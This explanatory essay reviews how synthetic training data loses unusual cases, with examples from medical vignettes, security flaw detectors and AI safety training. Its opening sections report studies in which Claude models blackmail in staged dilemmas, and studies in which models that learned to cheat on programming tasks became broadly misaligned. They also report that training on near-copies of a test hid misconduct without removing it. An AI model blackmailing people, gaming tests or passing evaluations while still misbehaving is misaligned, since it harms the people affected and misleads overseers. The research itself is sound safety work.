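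They tried to close the gap by generating thousands of dilemmas similar to the test, each with a response in which the assistant behaves well.

| Extra training | Misconduct in three staged dilemmas |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 near-copies of the test, with good behaviour | 15% |
| Near-copies in which the assistant also explains its values | about 3% |
| Nearly three times as much of the same | about 1% |
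| A much smaller set of advice to users who face dilemmas | about 1% |

*Results for Claude Sonnet 4.*

Training on the near-copies eventually almost eliminated misconduct on the test, but did not reduce it in separate audits of the model's behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained on such near-copies, had a blackmail rate close to zero. In situations far from its training, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on them. Kutasov and colleagues warn that this kind of training makes misconduct harder to detect without removing much of it. Here the safety training and the test shared a blind spot, which the researchers found using an independent test.

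The last row is more encouraging. In the advice examples, the user faces a dilemma and the assistant helps them think it through, which is quite different from the test. These examples worked as well as near-copies of the test with 28 times as much text, and the resulting model also did better on a broad audit. The quality of the answers was crucial. Claude revised each one using the relevant part of the constitution, and without this step the misconduct rate was 19%.

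The researchers also trained models on texts about the constitution and on invented stories in which an AI behaves admirably. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning. The stories were not about blackmail or the other staged dilemmas. A written description can therefore affect conduct in situations it doesn't mention, whereas a list of symptoms can't help with a symptom it omits.

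*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) supports this. Two models were each trained on synthetic documents about a different set of principles, then given identical fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour. They showed different values afterwards, so the documents had affected what the models learned from the examples.

The effect can be fragile. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a trading company whose charter has seven rules for choosing a ship's crew. They trained models on documents about all seven rules, then on examples that demonstrated only five. The models learned those five fully. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had not been trained on the charter documents. A smaller model, Gemma 3 27B, rose only from 26% to 37%. The gain was smaller still when the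 documents described the two rules without worked examples.

In another experiment, all the examples were ambiguous because the crew that the charter favoured was also the cheapest. After reading about the charter, GLM-4.5-Air followed it in 90% of new cases where the charter favoured a crew that wasn't the cheapest. The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with ones in which the cheapest crew was chosen over the one the charter favoured. The model now followed the charter only 13% of the time, though in conversation it endorsed the charter about as often as before.

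Those 164 examples were the only ones that distinguished the two motives. The rest fit both equally well, so no number of them could settle which motive the model should adopt. The experiment shows that a few unusual cases can have a large effect, good or bad. It used a fictional company and simpler training than the large laboratories use, so the percentages may not apply to their models.

Training on documents may also change a model's statements more than its behaviour. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained models on documents that presented cheating on programming tasks as acceptable. They hoped this would keep models that later learned to cheat from associating their cheating with generally bad character. The models' statements about cheating became more favourable, but the models still became broadly misaligned after learning to cheat. Telling models that cheating was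 acceptable while they were learning to cheat prevented this. The documents worked better for creating new associations than for overriding existing ones, which may help explain why the results differed between an invented charter and the established link between cheating and bad character.

One document may also supply the examples, the filter and the grades. In *"It's Just a Small Weapon"* (2026), one model writes questions to which one of a constitution's rules applies, and another answers them with access to the constitution. The researchers keep only the answers consistent with it, and in the next stage a third model rewards answers that comply with it. This is a sensible way to teach the rules, but if the constitution overlooks a situation, this process is unlikely to produce examples of it. Conflicts between two rules may appear only by accident. A test written from the same constitution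 would have the same gap.

### How far the medical and security findings apply

In safety training, good results on cases from the training source are weak evidence about how a model will do on other cases. The medical and security evidence supports this conclusion quite well. A flaw detector trained on catalogue programs did far worse on real ones, and the near-copies of Anthropic's dilemmas were similarly misleading. The problem has now appeared in safety training itself, so the conclusion no longer depends on an analogy with medicine and security.

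It is less certain that missing cases cause the failures. Most of the flaw detector's decline remained when it trained on realistic code, and the filter's trouble with advanced chemistry may likewise come from limited understanding. The cleanest comparison is in Checkervarty, where probes of the same design were trained on generated and existing conversations of the same kind. The probes trained on generated conversations performed worse. But a probe is a very simple model, so a large assistant might not lose as much from the same gap.

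A diagnostic model needs facts that its reference may omit, such as how often appendicitis occurs without pain. An assistant, by contrast, has already learned from pretraining what blackmail is and why people condemn it. Safety training mainly has to change how it uses that knowledge, so a modest amount of text about principles can affect its behavior in situations that no example describes. Where the training has no effect, the model may fall back on what it learned earlier. In a staged test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was drawing on fictional AIs from its pretraining.

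A developer can decide how a filter should treat a disputed request and write the decision into the policy, which in this respect makes policies more like statutes than textbooks. Discovering the disputes is the hard part, because training cases generated from a policy will not include the disputes its writers overlooked.

A set of simulated patients is worse if they all answer alike, whereas a developer wants an assistant to refuse blackmail every time. Rios-Sialer describes training for this kind of consistency as deliberate homogenisation and warns that it can narrow a model's output in unintended ways. For safety, the situations in the training data need to vary while the standard of conduct stays the same. Counting how many different answers a model gives would not capture this distinction.

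Finally, missing cases are harder to notice in tests of whether a capable AI system would secretly work against its users. Developers have few real examples of such conduct, so many of the tests are invented, and a gap in them could go unnoticed until the conduct occurs in use. By contrast, a hospital can compare generated patients with its real ones, and a company can review the harmless requests that its filter blocked.

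## How can generated data keep the unusual cases?

A developer can recover many of the lost cases by deciding what each case contains before a language model writes it. Of the six steps below, steps 1, 2 and 4 have reasonable experimental support, while steps 3 and 5 rest more on common sense. Nearly all of the steps need some information about real cases, even if it is only a table of frequencies.

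### 1. Fix the case profile first

A program chooses which features are present or absent, and the language model only puts them into words. Unusual patients then appear as often as the program chooses them.

In *Patient-Zero* (2025), Lai, Wang and colleagues generated patients this way without real records. A program drew each patient's age, sex, income, habits and other background from published frequencies, and a language model wrote the rest in stages. Without the controlled draw, the records resembled each other more, and their score for internal consistency fell from 95.9 to 86.3. *Privasis* (2026) similarly reports that generated private records became much less varied when the generator no longer received a chosen record type and format.

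*Knowledge-Infused Prompting* (2023) picked a medical topic and a writing style at random before ChatGPT wrote each text. Small models trained on these texts did about 8% better on average across 18 datasets than models trained with earlier methods.

A patient profile preserves variety only in the features it lists. The program in *Patient-Zero* samples a patient's background, but the language model writes the symptoms from a standard outline of the disease, so a thousand patients could differ in job and diet but all have the textbook illness. Lai and colleagues name "idealization bias" as their main limitation and warn that the records may lack rare anomalies and complex comorbidities.

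Some profiles are typical by design. The generator for *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026), a study of medical ethics, received each disease's symptoms in order of prevalence and wrote four or five sentences. This probably left little room for the less common symptoms.

### 2. Draw features from measured frequencies

For each feature, the program picks a random number between 0 and 1 and includes the feature if the number is below its measured frequency. A language model can't be trusted to make these random choices. Jang and colleagues' model answered A every time when it should have done so 70% of the time. They tried seven other prompts for drawing one answer at a time, but the average gap between the requested and actual distributions never fell below 0.43 on their scale from 0 to 1. Walking the model through a sampling algorithm failed because the algorithm needs a random number,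 and the numbers the model produced were not random.

When the model instead listed the probabilities in a single reply, the gap was only 0.03. If no reference gives a frequency, a developer could therefore ask a model to estimate it and have a program draw cases at that rate. But the prompts in that test had stated the right probabilities, and a model's own estimate may be poor. When the model had to estimate how Americans had answered 100 survey questions, the average gap was 0.22.

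Absent features need the same care. *CPGPrompt* (2026) generated test vignettes from clinical guidelines, some with profiles of the form "A and B, but not C". Such profiles are useful for cases near the boundary between two diagnoses, but they describe patients the guideline already covers. A profile should also distinguish a symptom that the doctor asked about and ruled out from one that nobody recorded, since real notes leave a lot out.

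To generate realistic combinations of features, the program needs data on which features occur together, such as the whole symptom patterns that *The Average Patient* copied from real people. A hospital that can't release individual patterns might release a table of how often each pair of features occurs together. Ten features make only 45 pairs, but the table would miss patterns that involve three or more features.

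### 3. Add second conditions and irrelevant findings

The program should choose any second condition before it generates the symptoms, because one disease can change how another presents. People with diabetes, for example, are more likely to have a heart attack without chest pain. A program that writes a standard heart attack case and then adds "also has diabetes" will miss this difference.

The irrelevant findings added to generated cases (distractors) should include some that point to another disease, as in the training data for RaDaR. Nobody has measured how much adding distractors contributes by itself. *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* added them to all its generated cases and had no version without them for comparison. Adding distractors also can't reproduce an undescribed interaction between two diseases.

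### 4. Ask for several cases at once, or fine-tune the generator

A developer without a table of features has to rely on the language model for variety. Zhang and colleagues, who traced much of the narrowing to raters' preference for familiar text, propose verbalized sampling, in which the developer asks the model for, say, five answers with their probabilities instead of one answer. They argue that the most typical reply to such a request is itself a varied set.

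| Request to the model | Variety of poems | Variety of stories | Variety of jokes | Maths score after training on the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer at a time | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 | 34.5% |
| A list of answers | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 | 42.1% |
| A list with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 | 45.5% |

*Variety of meaning is on a scale from 0 to 100, averaged over several models. The last column is for a small Qwen model trained on 1,000 questions written by GPT-4.1. It scored 40.7% without this training.*

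Verbalized sampling roughly doubled the variety of poems and jokes, but more than half of each gain came from just asking for a list. In the last column, which is more relevant to training data, the Qwen model got worse than with no extra training when it was trained on questions requested one at a time, but improved when the questions came from verbalized sampling. The test covered only mathematics, so it is unknown whether a diagnostic model would benefit as much.

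*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling had no clear advantage over asking for all the answers at once. On simple questions with many valid answers, up to 100 answers from GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possibilities when asking for them all at once and 87.2% with verbalized sampling. For a small Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 93.8%.

With verbalized sampling, a prompt can ask directly for unusual cases by requesting answers with a probability below, for example, 1%. In the creative-writing tests, variety rose as this threshold fell. But the stated probabilities are a poor guide to how common a case is. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) points out that the original paper tested them on closed lists, such as the names of US states, by comparing them with how often each answer appears in text. A symptom can be much more or less common in text than among patients.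 A developer could keep the suggested cases, have a doctor remove the impossible ones, and set the frequencies of the rest from real data.

A list of generated cases can also be too varied. Hu and colleagues note that when tuned models produce a random sequence, the most common result has no repeats, whereas real random sequences often repeat. Five patients generated in one request may likewise differ from each other more than five real patients in a waiting room.

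Fine-tuning is the more thorough remedy. In the September 2026 study by Skobelev and colleagues, training on more than about 3,000 human answers brought the variety of every model's answers close to the human level. The models' answers also became more accurate. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical gap between a model's distribution of answers and the real one fell from 0.32–0.76 before training to 0.06–0.11 with the full training data. The models also moved closer to the answers of people whom the researchers had excluded from training and validation.

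However, each training example was one person's answer to one question, so the study doesn't show that a fine-tuned model would combine several symptoms realistically. Fine-tuning on only a few hundred cases could even make the generator worse.

### 5. Place the case in real surroundings

The medical equivalent of GraftyVul's working host programs is a clinic's own note template, with its abbreviations, old diagnoses and paperwork. A model trained on notes written in this template has to find the relevant facts among the rest.

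Varied wording seems to help. *The Significance of Style Diversity in Annotation-Free Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) trained classifiers to recognise what a user wants from a message. More varied writing styles improved them, apparently by making it harder to rely on superficial cues. More varied topics helped one model and harmed another. Nobody seems to have trained diagnostic models on the same cases with and without realistic surrounding detail. Adding that detail also leaves the disease itself unchanged, so it doesn't turn a textbook case into an unusual one.

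### 6. Keep real cases in the mix

Real cases can contain features and combinations that the developer did not know to request. In the experiment by He and colleagues, training on a mix that was one-quarter real reports preserved most of a model's ability to predict real text, but not the variety of its output.

There is little direct evidence on how much a few real cases add to a downstream model. In *SMOTExT*, Bystroński, Hołysz and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to sort newsgroup posts by topic. It got 83.6% right after training on 1,000 real posts, 83.9% with 2,600 generated posts added, and 80.4% with the generated posts alone. The generator blended pairs of real posts, so even the 80.4% figure depended on real data.

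If 3% of patients were atypical, a random sample of 1,000 would include only about 30 of them. A hospital that can release only a few hundred records might therefore do better to choose atypical ones deliberately. The developer would then have to correct the model's probabilities, because the training data would overrepresent atypical patients.

### From profile to finished vignette

Suppose a developer wants a training case about a 74-year-old woman having a heart attack. The program first assigns her type 2 diabetes, then draws her symptoms from a table of heart attack symptom frequencies for older women with diabetes. The frequencies in this example are invented.

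| Symptom | Frequency | Random number | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest pain | 0.55 | 0.81 | Absent |
| Breathlessness | 0.50 | 0.22 | Present |
| Nausea | 0.30 | 0.11 | Present |
| Sweating | 0.25 | 0.64 | Absent |
| Pain in the arm or jaw | 0.25 | 0.90 | Absent |

If the symptoms were independent, about one in 26 of these patients would have exactly this pattern. The true share is probably higher, since patients without chest pain also tend not to have pain in the arm or jaw. A table of how often each pair of symptoms occurs together would capture this.

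The program then adds a sore knee from gardening and a request for more diabetes tablets. It marks chest pain as asked about and absent, and leaves sweating and arm pain unrecorded. The language model receives this profile, a clinic's note template and an instruction to add no other symptoms. The result might be:

> 74F, T2DM 12 yrs. Wants repeat metformin. R knee sore since weeding on Sunday, mild swelling, full movement. On way out says puffed on stairs since last night, feels sick, left her breakfast. No chest pain.

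Someone who has not seen the profile then lists the symptoms in the note, and the developer corrects any differences from the profile. This check keeps the patient's case, which a filter based on a second model's diagnosis would probably discard.

No doctor could diagnose a heart attack from this note alone, so its label should be that the patient needs an urgent heart tracing and blood test. The developer also needs notes that record "no chest pain" for similar patients whose breathlessness has another cause, such as a chest infection. Otherwise the downstream model could learn that those words are a sign of a heart attack.

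### SynGP500: tested or only plausible?

*SynGP500* (Songsiritat, 2025) applied several of these steps to Australian general practice. Songsiritat, a general practitioner (GP), chose conditions from the national GP training curriculum and weighted them using BEACH, a long-running study of why Australians visit GPs. GPT-5 then wrote 500 notes set in places from city clinics to remote outreach services. The notes imitate invented doctors with different habits, so they contain abbreviations and typing errors and vary in detail. A language model flagged possible errors, which Songsiritat then reviewed.

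In one note, a 57-year-old tiler has a swollen knee, ran out of diabetes tablets weeks ago and needs forms completed for public housing. The doctor takes blood on the spot because the tiler often misses appointments. This mix of competing problems is believable, but the knee complaint is typical, since kneeling at work is a classic cause of this kind of swelling. Another note gives the textbook description of a skin infection with honey-coloured crusts. In both notes, most of the untidy details are outside the main complaint.

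The reasons for visiting in the notes match BEACH fairly well, with most of the 27 named categories within one or two percentage points. However, the catch-all category "other", where less common reasons would mostly fall, makes up 28.1% of visits in the notes, compared with 40.4% in BEACH. Songsiritat attributes this difference to a deliberate emphasis on the curriculum. The comparison also doesn't show whether patients with the same condition differ from each other as real patients do.

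Songsiritat tested the notes on a model, but the test could not establish their realism. The model had to find medical terms in text and match them to a standard vocabulary. After training on the notes, its F1 score rose from 0.61 to 0.70 on the measure that Songsiritat considers most clinically relevant. The test set was 19 fictional notes that Songsiritat had written and labelled. Songsiritat did not compare the model with one trained on tidier notes, so any Australian medical text might have helped as much. The claim that untidy notes prepare models for real practice is therefore plausible but untested. Songsiritat plans a comparison with real notes, pending ethics approval.

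### How to check the result

A developer should compare combinations of features as well as averages. Lai and colleagues found no significant difference between their patients and published figures for individual background attributes, and they also checked a few combinations, such as age with obesity. For symptoms, the comparison would cover how many of the listed features each patient has, how often each pair of features occurs, and how often two patients with the same disease match exactly. Ten features, each present or absent, can form 1,024 patterns, so a few hundred real patients are enough to compare pairs but not every pattern.

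Expert opinion is a weak substitute. In *Patient-Zero*, four physicians judged 61% of the generated records and 75% of the real ones to be written by people. They tended to attribute complete, logical records to people and untidy ones to AI, so a developer who relied on their approval could end up with cases that are too neat.

Choosing the clearest examples can also make training data worse. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) compared 112 ways of generating examples of unwanted model behaviour, such as flattery. The more successfully a method produced the target behaviour, the worse the detectors trained on its output tended to be. Scores that also included coherence and variety were a better predictor of detector quality, though still a modest one.

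The decisive test uses real atypical cases. Chouayfati and colleagues took their atypical patients from published case reports, which can reveal a model's weaknesses but can't show how often it would fail in a clinic. To estimate the failure rate, researchers need to go through patients in the order they arrive and pick out the atypical ones without looking at the model's answers.

A developer needs many atypical patients to show that a model rarely fails on them. If a model's true failure rate is p, the chance that it makes no mistakes in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 300 cases, this chance is 5% when p is about 1%. A developer who sees no failures in 300 atypical cases can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate on such cases is below about 1%. A single failure raises the limit to about 1.6%.

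If 3% of intake is atypical, the developer needs about 10,000 real cases to find 300 atypical ones (300 ÷ 0.03), and about 11,000 to be 95% sure of finding at least 300. Even then, the limit on the failure rate applies to atypical patients as a whole. If the 300 fall into ten equal groups, a perfect score on the 30 cases in one group only shows that the failure rate there is probably below 10%.

None of the six steps can deliberately produce a feature that appears in neither the reference nor the data. In January 2020, references did not list loss of smell as a sign of COVID-19. A generator that added irrelevant findings at random might have given the symptom to a few generated patients, but it would have marked it as irrelevant, teaching the downstream model to ignore it. Developers can learn of such a feature only from new patients, which is a good reason to keep collecting real cases after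 a model is in use.
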